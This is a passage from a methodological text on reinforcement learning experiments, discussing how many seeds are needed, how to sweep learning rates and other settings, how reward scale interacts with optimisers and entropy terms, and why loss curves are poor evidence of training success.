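| 2 points | about 99 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Gains of two or three points are common in published work and a hundred seeds are not, so Verma concludes that most reported gains of this size would not survive the calculation. (A caption in the same chapter calls a 5-point gain "already defensible" with three seeds. That looks like a slip, since the formula and the table beneath it call for 16.)

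The value of s has to come from complete runs with different seeds. Verma warns against substituting the fluctuation between successive checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of a finite test set. Both are convenient because they require only one training run, but neither measures how far apart two runs will end up.

For the difference that Mendi and Bent observed, D is 0.0557. Averaging the two variances gives an s of about 0.067, so the formula gives 23 runs per reward, or 46 in all. They report two to three hours of training per run, so the 40 additional runs would take 80 to 120 hours. That is a lot for one comparison in a paper with many others, but it is feasible.

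The figure of 23 is uncertain. With only six runs, the 95% interval for s corresponds to anywhere from 9 to 186 runs per reward, even assuming that both rewards have the same spread. The observed D is uncertain too, and if the true difference were half as large, the requirement would rise to about 90. Before looking at any results, it is better to set D to the smallest difference that would matter for the purpose at hand and to fix the number of seeds. Researchers who keep adding seeds until the difference becomes significant will eventually get a significant result even if there is no true difference.

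Reducing the spread s works as well as adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model with weights compressed to four bits had about a third of the spread of the uncompressed version, so it needed only about 7 seeds instead of 56. This is attractive, but someone must first estimate both spreads from enough runs to trust the ratio.

Tomilin and colleagues could run training fast enough to measure how additional seeds reduce uncertainty. They trained seven methods for safe reinforcement learning and one ordinary method on eight simulated tasks, with 20 seeds each. They compared algorithms rather than objectives, but the noise is of the same kind. The typical 95% interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. It narrowed slowly after that, and they used ten seeds for their main results.

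Averages over tasks hide large differences. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on the two easiest navigation tasks but around 30% on three harder ones, where an agent sometimes fails to learn anything useful. The number of seeds needed therefore depends on the task.

On two tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target and an agent pushing a block, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three. The first three runs agreed by chance, as the other 17 showed. Tomilin and colleagues point out that no one could have known this from the narrow interval alone. With few seeds, the estimate and the estimate of its error both come from the same small sample, so when the runs are misleadingly alike, both are wrong.

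### Some outcomes vary between seeds and others do not

The same training runs can vary widely across seeds on one measurement but little on another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found this in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, when they taught language models to reason in Greek. For this part of the work they used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, without reward or trial and error. The seed controlled only the order of the data and some of the initial weights.

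They had spent weeks interpreting differences in accuracy between training recipes before they repeated one recipe with three seeds:

| Seed | Accuracy | Answers not in the requested format | Reasoning in Greek | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 100% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 100% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 100% | 152 words |

The range in accuracy was 7.7 points, larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs of the *same* recipe has a standard deviation of about 6.2 points, and two such runs would typically differ by several points. They calculated that, for 90% power, they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points.

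Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that their noise estimate is uncertain. With only three runs, the standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. They also measured it for only one recipe on one family of models, so applying it to the others is an assumption.

The language of the reasoning hardly varied between the trained versions. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning traces was in Greek. Afterwards, between 97% and 99% were in every version. A few runs are more than enough to show a change that large. The researchers note that a percentage so close to 100 has little room to vary, so they consider the steady length of the reasoning better evidence of stability.

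One effect on accuracy did hold up, a 6.9-point drop from adding a second phase of training on answers without reasoning. The drop is smaller than the range across three seeds, but the estimate comes from 15 independently trained models, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0008. So an effect smaller than the spread between runs can be real, but detecting it takes replication. Comparing an effect with the range of a few seeds can show that it might be noise, but not whether it is.

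*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) reports that differences between rewards did hold across seeds in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models on programming problems with six rewards of increasing strictness. The most lenient gave credit to a program that passed every test with an input shorter than 100, the next raised the limit to 1,000, and so on up to the strictest, which required the program to pass every test. A slow program can do well under the lenient rewards because it is not tested on large inputs.

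All the models then took the same complete set of tests on new problems. On hard problems, models trained with lenient rewards more often ran out of time or memory, while those trained with strict rewards more often gave wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues report that this trade-off persisted across random seeds for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. At the larger size, they also found it in three kinds of training: reasoning alone, reasoning with a programming tool, and work in a full coding environment.

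Because the rewards form a graded series, each run is more informative than it would be in a comparison of two rewards. If strictness made no difference, six runs with six rewards would fall in the predicted order only once in 720 times, so even a roughly correct order is unlikely to be luck. Zheng and colleagues also plot many checkpoints from each run. These show how the behaviour developed, but ten checkpoints from one run do not count as ten runs.

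The share of hard problems solved hardly changed from one reward to the next, so someone who looked only at that score would have concluded, with any number of seeds, that the reward made no difference. The assignment claim was close to false for that score, but it was true for how the programs failed.

Conversely, runs with different seeds can reach similar scores with different policies. In *A Score Is Not a Policy*, Chadha (2026) studied a small network that solves puzzles in eight passes. After the first pass, one part of the network, the manager, issues a guiding signal to the rest. After each later pass except the last, it can keep or replace the signal. The manager learned when to replace the signal by training on prediction errors and related losses, without a reward to maximise. After the first run gave an odd result, Chadha ran two more, with the seeds and the evaluation fixed in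 advance.

| Seed | Accuracy | Most common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | replaced the signal once, after pass 2 (99% of puzzles) |
| 1 | 48.6% | many different schedules; never replaced it on 34% |
| 2 | 47.5% | never replaced it on 79% |

The three managers' scores are within two points of each other and would pass as a successful replication in a table of results, but the managers follow different rules. From the first run alone, Chadha might have concluded that this kind of training makes a flexible manager always act at the same fixed time, but the runs with the other two seeds refuted that.

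Researchers who want to attribute a behaviour to an objective therefore have to compare that behaviour across seeds. A stable score is not enough, because quite different policies can achieve the same score. For instance, when the coffee robot's two routes have equal returns, every run could score the same even though the seed determines which route the robot takes.

### When every seed agrees

Suppose now that the behaviour itself is the same in every run under A, and different but equally consistent under B. How much this establishes depends on the number of runs. If a fraction q of all possible runs would behave differently, the chance that n runs all miss the exception is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest fraction of exceptions that unanimous runs leave plausible:

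| Unanimous runs | Exceptions could still be as common as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

Three seeds can therefore all show a behaviour that most runs would not. If one in three runs of the Greek recipe ends with low accuracy, as its three seeds suggest, then about 30% of sets of three runs would include no such run and would make the recipe look stable.

The assignment claim is only that the two distributions differ, so an occasional exception under either objective would not refute it. Five runs per objective without an exception are already strong evidence for the claim (p ≈ 0.008), but they don't guarantee that the next robot trained under B will keep off the ramp.

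Running more seeds varies only what the seed controls. Mendi and Bent started all six runs from the same copy of Qwen3-8B, with the same learning rate and group size of eight. Every run therefore began with any leanings that model had, and a different starting model might respond to the two rewards differently. Repeated seeds support the assignment claim only for the settings used, including the starting weights when training begins from an existing model.

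More seeds also don't remove systematic errors, which undermine the claim that training reached the optimum. Mendi and Bent describe a weakness of this kind in GRPO. When all eight answers to a prompt make the same wrong decision, they all earn zero under either reward. None is above the group's average, so the prompt produces no update. Both objectives rank the right decision higher, but when the model is confidently wrong, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce, whatever the seed.

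Chadha's three managers also shared a failing. Chadha froze each manager's network and swapped the learned rule for fixed schedules for replacing the signal. In all three networks, the best fixed schedule was more accurate than the manager's own choices, by 2.05, 0.34 and 0.06 points. The 0.06-point gap is too small to mean much, since the best of several schedules will look good partly by luck. The 2.05-point gap is substantial. Chadha found it by comparing the learned policy with alternatives inside the same network, and comparing seeds could not have revealed it.

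## Varying the learning rate and other settings

Mendi and Bent trained all six models at the same learning rate, so their results cannot show whether the two rewards would compare the same way at another rate. To find out, researchers sweep over learning rates, batch sizes or other settings and check whether the difference in behaviour remains.

When the settings change, the difference can stay the same size, shrink or change direction. For the coffee robot, the difference measured at settings h was a sum of three bracketed terms, and only the last one, e(A, h) − e(B, h), depends on h. If that term changes with h, the objective and the settings *interact*. Changing the learning rate can have a large effect on behaviour without any interaction, if it shifts the policies under both objectives by the same amount.

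### Crossing objectives with learning rates

The usual design is *factorial*: researchers train every objective at every learning rate, with several seeds for each combination. Two objectives, two rates and five seeds make 20 runs. Here are two invented outcomes for the coffee robot, given as the average share of test trips on the short route:

| | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust case:** objective A | 0.95 | 0.85 |
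| objective B | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| difference | +0.90 | +0.75 |
| **Reversing case:** objective A | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| objective B | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| difference | +0.60 | −0.40 |

In the robust case, the difference shrinks a little but keeps its direction. In the reversing case, the average over both rates is +0.10, which looks like a slight lean towards the short route under A but doesn't match the result at either rate. Researchers should look at each rate separately before they average.

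The assignment claim can be true at both learning rates even when the difference reverses between them, because changing the objective changes the policies each time. The robustness claim fails if it includes a direction, such as "A leads to more short trips than B". The reversal also counts against the optimum claim, because the behaviour that scores highest under an objective does not depend on the learning rate. If each objective has a single best behaviour, at least one of the four averages must be some distance from its objective's best behaviour. A sweep can therefore refute the optimum claim at some settings, but finding no change does not confirm it.

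Interactions take many runs to detect. With n seeds per combination and a standard deviation of s between runs, the average difference over the two rates has a standard error of s/√n, while the change in the difference from one rate to the other has a standard error of 2s/√n. Detecting a change as large as the average difference therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting the average difference itself, and detecting a change half that size takes sixteen times as many. Researchers who report no significant interaction with three or five seeds may have had too few runs to find one.

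### Rewards that change places

Reversals occur with real learning algorithms. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) looked for them in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It is hungry on every step except the one right after it eats. The task score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

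Each reward in this experiment consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues let each number take nine values from −1 to 1, discarded the rewards that plainly favour staying at the water and drinking, and kept 5,196. At each of two learning rates, 0.25 and 0.05, they trained ten agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of every action in every state and updates its estimates after each step. They ranked the rewards by the task score that the agents accumulated during training.

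The two rankings had little in common, with a Kendall's tau of 0.11. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, about 55% of the pairs of rewards kept their order when the learning rate changed, and about 45% swapped.

Some of that shuffling must be noise. Many of the thousands of rewards will have similar scores, and training ten new agents on each would reorder them even at the same learning rate. It would help to know the tau between two rankings that differ only in their seeds, but the table of correlations covers only rankings from different settings.

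Retests of individual rewards are better evidence. For each comparison of settings in Q-learning, Booth and colleagues took the three rewards whose scores had changed most and trained 1,000 new agents at each setting. New agents were needed because the largest of 5,196 changes are bound to be partly due to luck. All nine changes appeared again in the new agents. For one reward, the average score was about 28,000 at a learning rate of 0.25 and 78,000 at 0.05.

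They also retested the rewards that had come out on top. Call the winner at the lower rate X and the winner at the higher rate Y. The averages over 1,000 agents, taken from the midpoints of the reported intervals, show the two changing places:

| Reward | Rate 0.25 | Rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 54,000 | 98,000 |
| Y | 77,000 | 87,000 |

X's advantage at 0.05 is the less certain half of this result. The 90% intervals for the two rewards overlap there, although a rank test gives a p-value of 0.01. The overlap is only a weak objection, because the intervals come from Hoeffding's bound, which depends on the possible range of scores, not their observed variation.

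X gives a reward of 0.5 on every step without hunger and -0.05 on every other step. Over 200 steps, this adds up to 0.55 times the task score, minus 10, so X ranks policies exactly as the task score does, apart from the effect of discounting later rewards. Y is an odder choice, since it gives 1 when the agent is fed but thirsty and only 0.05 when it is fed and not thirsty. Yet at a learning rate of 0.25, agents trained on Y got a higher task score than agents trained on X. The way X ranks policies can't explain this result, so the explanation must lie in how the agents learned at that rate.

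Booth and colleagues found a similar dependence on the algorithm. They trained agents on 107 rewards with four algorithms, and the tau between any two algorithms' rankings was between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward scored 232,000 with DDQN, which learns the value of each action with a neural network, and almost nothing with A2C, which adjusts the policy directly. In a retest with 30 agents per algorithm, it averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The gap shrank by almost half, as one would expect of a case chosen for being extreme. This example involves only one reward, so it doesn't show two rewards changing places.

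The result may not fully apply to finished policies. The task score accumulates throughout training, so a reward that leads to slow learning scores badly even if the agent ends with an excellent policy. Part of the disagreement between the rankings may therefore come from differences in learning speed. Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one environment.

Their results for the discount factor are harder to interpret because this setting is arguably part of the objective. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A meal ten steps away keeps 90% of its value at 0.99 and 0.1% at 0.5, so the best policy may itself be different. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 or 0.5 also reshuffled the rankings, with tau between 0.04 and 0.12 across the three pairs. The learning rate does not affect which policy is optimal, so its figure of 0.11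 is easier to interpret.

Designers often arrive at a reward by trial and error. In Booth and colleagues' survey, 22 of the 24 practitioners had designed their most recent reward this way. Such a reward may suit the learning rate its designer was using. If researchers then compare it with a new objective at that rate, they give the original reward an advantage unrelated to how the two objectives rank policies.

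### A difference that kept its direction

A study of simulated drug trials had a happier result. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained a policy to run early cancer trials, which look for the highest dose with an acceptable rate of serious side effects. After each group of three patients, the policy lowers, keeps or raises the dose. The basic reward is +1 if the trial ends with the right recommendation and −1 if it does not. A second version also subtracts 0.05 for every serious side effect. Yuan trained five seeds with each reward at each of two learning rates and counted the average number of serious side effects per trial:

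| Learning rate | With penalty | Without penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.51 | 9.77 | 3.26 |
| 0.00003 | 6.97 | 9.06 | 2.09 |

The difference is more than five standard errors at the higher rate and more than three at the lower, so the assignment claim holds at both. The measured difference is 1.17 smaller at the lower rate, but that change has a standard error of about 0.86, and five seeds per combination are too few to tell whether it is real.

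Yuan also varied the batch size and the strength of a bonus for random behaviour, one at a time and with three seeds. In every combination, patients had between 2.9 and 4.2 fewer side effects per trial under the penalty. This is decent support for the robustness claim, although the two learning rates differ only by a factor of about three.

The sweep also gives weak evidence that training with the standard settings did not reach the optimum under the penalty. With the penalty, policies trained on batches four times the standard size scored better on their own reward (−0.110 against −0.132) and caused fewer side effects (5.80 against 6.63). If these differences hold up with more than three seeds, the standard settings made the two objectives look more alike than they are.

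### When a bigger reward acts like a bigger learning rate

Even if researchers use the same learning rate for both objectives, the training may not be equivalent. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that define a policy, α for the learning rate and ∇J for the gradient, the direction in which the expected return J rises fastest. Plain gradient ascent repeats the update

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

Multiplying every reward by c also multiplies J and its gradient by c. The update becomes θ + αc∇J(θ), the same as using a learning rate of cα with the original rewards.

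Suppose the coffee robot learns by plain gradient ascent, and that under A it learns the short route at a rate of 0.1 but hardly changes at 0.001. Let objective 100A be A with every reward multiplied by 100. At a shared rate of 0.001, robots trained on 100A learn as if the rate were 0.1 and take the short route, while robots trained on A take either route about equally often. This difference would recur with every new set of seeds, even though both objectives rank all policies identically.

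Several common methods cancel the factor c. The optimiser Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so multiplying the whole gradient by c changes almost nothing. This applies to the planner in the Reactivity Maze, so one learning rate can suit the three free energies even if their sizes differ. In Q-learning with a table that starts at zero, multiplying the rewards by c multiplies every entry in the table by c, so the agent still prefers the same actions. The reversals in Hungry Thirsty are therefore unlikely to result from differences in scale, but may well result from the pattern of the four numbers.

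Mendi and Bent used GRPO, which in its standard form subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. This also removes c, but it changes the relative weight of the reward's parts. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and some correct answers earn a bonus of 0.3. If four of eight answers are correct and none earns the bonus, the normalised rewards are +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the others. If all eight are correct and four earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.3 and 1.0, which also become +1 and −1. The bonus therefore has as much effect in the second group as correctness has in the first, even if the researcher meant 0.3 to express a mild preference, and a bonus of 0.03 would have the same effect.

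The factor c matters in a different way if the training objective contains a second term. Many algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. With weight τ and entropy H, the quantity to maximise is J + τH. Multiplying the rewards by c gives

cJ + τH = c[J + (τ/c)H]

which amounts to dividing the entropy weight by c. This is a different objective with a different best policy. For a coffee robot that chooses its route once per trip under A, the best probability p of taking the short route satisfies

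p / (1 − p) = exp[c(16 − 12)/τ]

With τ = 4, the best p is 0.73 for the original rewards, 0.52 if they are a tenth as large and more than 0.999 if they are ten times as large, so a perfect optimiser would find three different policies. The same happens with a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy and is common in language model training. Researchers who sweep the weight of either term are varying the objective, even if their code lists the weight among the settings.

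Normalising the estimates of how good each action was is meant to let one learning rate and one entropy weight suit many reward scales. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) tested such methods in more than 4.3 million runs of PPO, a widely used algorithm, on simulated robots. The kinds of normalisation that improved PPO's best scores also made it depend more on tuning for each task, and the others made little difference. So even if the reward scale cancels out in the formulas, a shared setting isn't guaranteed to be fair.

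### A shared grid or separate tuning

Researchers can use a *shared grid*, training policies on both objectives at the same set of learning rates and comparing them at each rate. They can also use *separate tuning*, finding the best learning rate for each objective and comparing the policies trained at those rates.

A shared grid of learning rates keeps the objective as the only deliberate difference between the runs, as the assignment claim requires, but a rate may suit one objective and not the other. Separate tuning gives each objective a better chance of reaching its best policy, so it is more relevant to the optimum claim. However, it compares two combinations of objective and learning rate, rather than the objectives alone. For this comparison to be fair, both objectives need the same range of rates, number of trials and rule for choosing the best rate.

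That rule should use each objective's own return. If researchers picked the rate at which the robots' routes differed most, they would bias the comparison towards the result they were testing for. A task score shared across objectives is also risky, because it can favour a setting at which training on one objective fails in a way that happens to raise the score.

The choice of settings can considerably change the size of a result. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) compared four methods that learn to reach goals from fixed data. The methods estimate progress towards a goal differently but use the same procedure to turn the estimates into a policy. For each method, the researchers tried 64 combinations of the learning rate and a setting that controls how strongly the policy favours promising actions, with five seeds per combination. On a maze task, the methods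 QRL and GCIQL had success rates of 84% and 70% at their best combinations, a gap of 14 points. Averaged over all 64 combinations, the rates were 66% and 34%, a gap of 32 points.

For QRL, 59% of the combinations came within a tenth of its best success rate, compared with 3% for GCIQL, or two combinations out of 64. Someone who picked one combination at random and used it for both methods would probably have found QRL near its best and GCIQL far below its own. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the order was reversed, at 2% for QRL and 28% for GCIQL. So how easy a method or an objective is to tune depends on the task.

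Adkins and colleagues propose a way to measure what sharing a setting costs. They scale scores so that tasks are comparable, take the average score with the best setting for each task, and subtract the average score with the best single setting for all tasks. The same subtraction works with objectives in place of tasks. Suppose each objective's own return, scaled so that 1 is very good, comes out as follows:

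| Objective | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Separate tuning gives an average of 0.9. The best shared rate, 0.01, gives an average of 0.7, so sharing a rate lowers the average by 0.2. If this difference were near zero, the choice between the two approaches would hardly matter. Researchers who have run the shared grid already have the numbers to calculate it, and they can report the comparison between policies at each rate alongside the comparison between the tuned policies.

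### The luck of the best setting

Tuning also introduces a bias, because the setting with the highest average over a few seeds is likely to have had lucky seeds. If ten settings are equally good, the highest of their averages will be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. With three seeds and the spread of 5 points that Verma measured between runs, this is an overestimate of more than 4 points. The overestimate is larger for an objective whose runs vary more, so tuning both objectives equally does not make their biases equal.

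With the discount factor at 0.8, one of the 5,196 rewards Booth and colleagues tested had the best average, based on ten agents. When they trained 1,000 new agents on it, the average was about 88,000, while reward X, which had not ranked first at that setting, averaged about 107,000.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often tuning on few seeds leads to wrong conclusions. They ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting of a large sweep, in six small environments, to establish the correct order of the algorithms. They then drew small samples from these runs to imitate 10,000 papers, each of which tuned and compared the algorithms with fewer seeds. The table gives the share that reported a wrong order:

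| Runs | Acrobot | Cartpole | CliffWorld | LunarLander | MountainCar | PuddleWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 7% | 54% | 16% | 22% | 18% |
| 10 | 31% | 0% | 19% | 7% | 9% | 16% |
| 30 | 22% | 0% | 14% | 1% | 7% | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages do not apply directly to comparisons of two objectives, because ranking four algorithms is harder and the outcome here is a score rather than a behaviour. Researchers who tune objectives still face the same source of error, because they also pick the best of several noisy averages.

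The remedy is to choose the settings with a few runs and then discard those runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend sweeping with fewer than 30 runs per setting, picking one setting for all environments, and estimating performance from many new runs, for instance 100. This takes a manageable amount of compute because only one setting needs the new runs. To compare two objectives in the same way, researchers can tune each on a few seeds and measure behaviour on new ones.

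### Settings compared with seeds

With 50 training runs per objective, researchers could use 50 seeds at one setting or five seeds at each of ten settings. The largest recent evidence on this choice comes from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, by Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026). They trained ten algorithms on up to 114 fixed datasets of robot control and video games, with about 200 settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. They repeated one good setting from each pair with five seeds.

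Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the pairs, and in 83% after the researchers removed outlying settings. Omi and colleagues conclude that more seeds cannot make up for a poorly explored range of settings. But the 92% depends on how wide the range was, since a wide range includes many settings that nobody would use. Among the best quarter of the settings, scores varied about as much as they did between seeds. Choosing that quarter by score necessarily reduces the variation, so the variation in a sensible sweep probably lies between these results. Even if it is only as large as in the best quarter, a comparison that varies only the seed leaves out a source of variation about as large as the one it measures.

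The study compares algorithms by their scores, so it is only indirect evidence about objectives and behaviour. But it raises a problem for the common practice of varying only the learning rate. Most of the algorithms were sensitive mainly to one, two or three settings, and those settings differed between datasets. In the video games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. In robot control, network size mattered most for one algorithm, the discount factor for another and the number of denoising steps for a third. Similar results across learning rates may therefore mean only that a different setting mattered.

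### What a sweep has to report

Readers need to know the range of settings tested to judge a robustness claim, and Nuijten and de Vries do not state this range in their text. A useful report lists every value tested for each setting, the number of seeds run at each point, and the settings that stayed fixed. The learning rate multiplies the size of each update, so its range is better measured by ratios than by differences. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 span a factor of 100, while 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 span only a factor of 3.

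A paper should also report the behaviour measured under each objective at every point on the grid. An average over the grid can hide settings where the difference reverses, and a phrase such as "similar results" can hide a difference that shrinks steadily towards one end. If the best return for either objective lies at the edge of the grid, the researchers should extend the grid, because better policies may lie just beyond it. Omi and colleagues made a similar check and found that their best settings were hardly more likely than other settings to lie near an edge.

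Researchers should also report failed runs and the rule for calling a run a failure. Suppose four of ten runs under B break down at a high learning rate and none do under A. If the researchers drop those four, they compare all the robots trained under A with only the robots whose training succeeded under B. Seeds no longer make the two groups comparable, and any difference may come from the exclusion. The researchers should instead show the results with and without the failures, or exclude that learning rate for both objectives and state the narrower range.

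The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of settings, and five settings with five values each already have 3,125. Varying the settings one at a time, as Yuan did, takes fewer runs but misses any effect that appears only when two of them change together. Another way to reduce the number of runs is to draw combinations at random from the whole range and train both objectives at each. If the difference has the same direction in all of 30 random combinations, then, by the calculation used earlier for unanimous seeds, exceptions could still make up about 10% of the range. With one run per objective at each combination, that 10% includes exceptions due to the seed.

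The bound applies only to combinations of settings the researchers could have drawn. If they drew learning rates between 0.01 and 0.3 and always used the same network, 30 agreements out of 30 provide no evidence about a rate of 0.001 or a larger network.

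## Loss curves and longer training

The amount of training is a setting, like the learning rate, but many researchers choose it by training until the loss curve looks flat. How much a flat curve shows depends on the quantity plotted.

### When the loss is the objective

Even when the loss is the objective itself, as in the Reactivity Maze, a plateau in the loss curve doesn't necessarily mean training has found the best plan, or even one better than similar plans. The curve also flattens wherever the gradient is very small.

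Small slopes can last a long time. Suppose the coffee robot chooses its route once per trip, and a single adjustable number θ sets the probability of the short route, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Under objective A, the short route is worth 16 and the long one 12. The expected return is therefore 12 + 4p, and it rises with θ at a rate of 4p(1 − p). The robot starts at θ = −8, where it takes the short route on about one trip in 3,000. To keep luck out of it, let the algorithm know the slope exactly and use plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.1:

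| Updates | Trips on the short route | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 12.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 12.00 |
| 7,000 | 0.5% | 12.02 |
| 7,600 | 97% | 15.9 |

For 7,000 updates, the return seems to have settled at 12, even though there is no noise and no suboptimal local maximum. The slope is tiny when p is tiny, so p grows slowly. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 updates would have seen a flat curve with every seed.

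### What PPO's loss measures

In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy or predict its returns, the plotted loss is often a different quantity from the objective. The algorithm PPO, for instance, maximises a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the return that it can calculate from a batch of recent experience.

For each action in the batch, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. Let Â be the estimated *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. The surrogate in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) is the average over the batch of

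min(r × Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

where clip keeps r between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the surrogate gives no extra credit for making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad one less than 0.8 times as likely. This removes the incentive to change the policy a lot on the strength of one batch.

At the start of each batch, the new policy is still the old one, so every r is 1 and the surrogate equals the average advantage. That average is about zero for any policy, good or bad, because advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's own average. A coffee robot under A that uses the short route on half its trips can raise the surrogate by 0.4 before the limits stop it. A robot that uses the short route on 1% or 99% of its trips can raise the surrogate by less than 0.02. The loss curves for the 1% and 99% robots would both be close to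 zero, although their returns are about 12 and 16.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared the surrogate with the true return on simulated robots. Early in training the two agreed fairly well. Later, changes to the policy that raised the surrogate often lowered the return, and for PPO this was still true with several orders of magnitude more data.

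They also compared the gradients that PPO and a related algorithm estimate from about 2,000 steps of experience with a far more accurate estimate from ten million steps. The directions were only loosely related, and sometimes unrelated or opposite. The agents still kept improving, so PPO can work well even when its loss is a poor indicator of how good the policy is.

### Low prediction error with wrong predictions

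Many algorithms also train a network to predict returns. A common loss is the square of the *temporal-difference error*, which for a single step is

Q(s, a) − [reward + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted return after taking action a in situation s, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The target includes the network's own prediction for the next situation and action, so the prediction and the target can be wrong together. The *Bellman error* is the average of this error over chance outcomes.

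Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, give a simple example. If γ is 0.99 and every prediction is 100 too high, the target is 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. Predictions that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also have an average absolute Bellman error of 1. A plot of this error would look the same in both cases, although the first set of predictions is a hundred times further from the truth.

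Incomplete data make matters worse. If the data never show what happens after some action, a network can choose any value for the missing step that makes the visible steps consistent. Fujimoto and colleagues compared two ways of learning to predict the returns of a fixed policy, using data from a noisier version of it. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) reduces the Bellman error directly. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) holds the target still for a while, fits the predictions to it and then updates the target. On a simulated humanoid with the noisiest data, the results were:

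| Method | Squared Bellman error | Error in predicted returns |
|---|---|---|
| BRM | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| FQE | 483.69 | 0.10 |

The method with a Bellman error thousands of times larger made much better predictions.

Ilyas and colleagues found a similar gap in agents that were still learning. The prediction network's training loss was low and stable, but its predictions were off from the true returns by about 50%.

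The loss can still be informative. When Fujimoto and colleagues looked at one algorithm at a time, using data from the policy under evaluation, Bellman error and prediction error were strongly correlated. Wrong predictions can also still lead to the right actions. If every prediction is 100 too high, the best action still has the highest prediction. So a settled temporal-difference loss doesn't establish how accurate the predictions are or how good the policy is.

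### Why losses under different objectives have different sizes

A final loss of 2 under one objective and 8 under another doesn't show that training succeeded better under the first. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, the planning objective adds a correction to the marginal objective. With eight equally likely actions at each of three steps, this correction is 3 × log 8, or about 6.2, so the same plan could produce two losses that differ by 6.2.

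Prediction losses also depend on the scale and randomness of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the squared errors by 100. Under objective B with a penalty of 60, the coffee robot loses an extra 60 points on one in ten trips across the ramp. Even a perfect prediction of the average has a mean squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 × 60² = 324 on that step, compared with zero under A, so the loss under B would look bad even when no better prediction was possible.

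Researchers can still compare losses between runs with the same objective. To compare policies trained on different objectives, they need a measurement that means the same thing for every policy, such as the share of trips that take the short route.

### Which budget to vary

Longer training can mean more updates, more experience per update or, for language models, more attempts at each prompt (*rollouts*). These are not interchangeable, because more updates don't correct a gradient that is wrong because it was estimated from too little data, and more data per update doesn't help if training ends after ten updates.

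*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) varied several of these budgets while training an 8-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems. Larger batches performed worse at first but reached higher final performance. Using 8, 16, 24 or 32 rollouts per prompt made almost no difference when the total number of rollouts per batch was fixed. A paper that reports stable behaviour "across budgets" should therefore specify which budgets it varied.

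Training lengths, like learning rates, should differ by factors, such as 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 updates. For the coffee robot above, this series shows that the route changes between 4,000 and 8,000 updates. Five values between 5,000 and 6,000 would all give the same result and look like strong agreement.

Researchers can often use one long run to measure performance at several training budgets by testing the policy at intermediate points. This fails under the common practice of shrinking the learning rate to zero on a schedule, because a policy halfway through such a run has trained at higher rates than one whose complete run was half as long. The schedule also flattens the loss curve by itself, because the updates become too small to change the policy.

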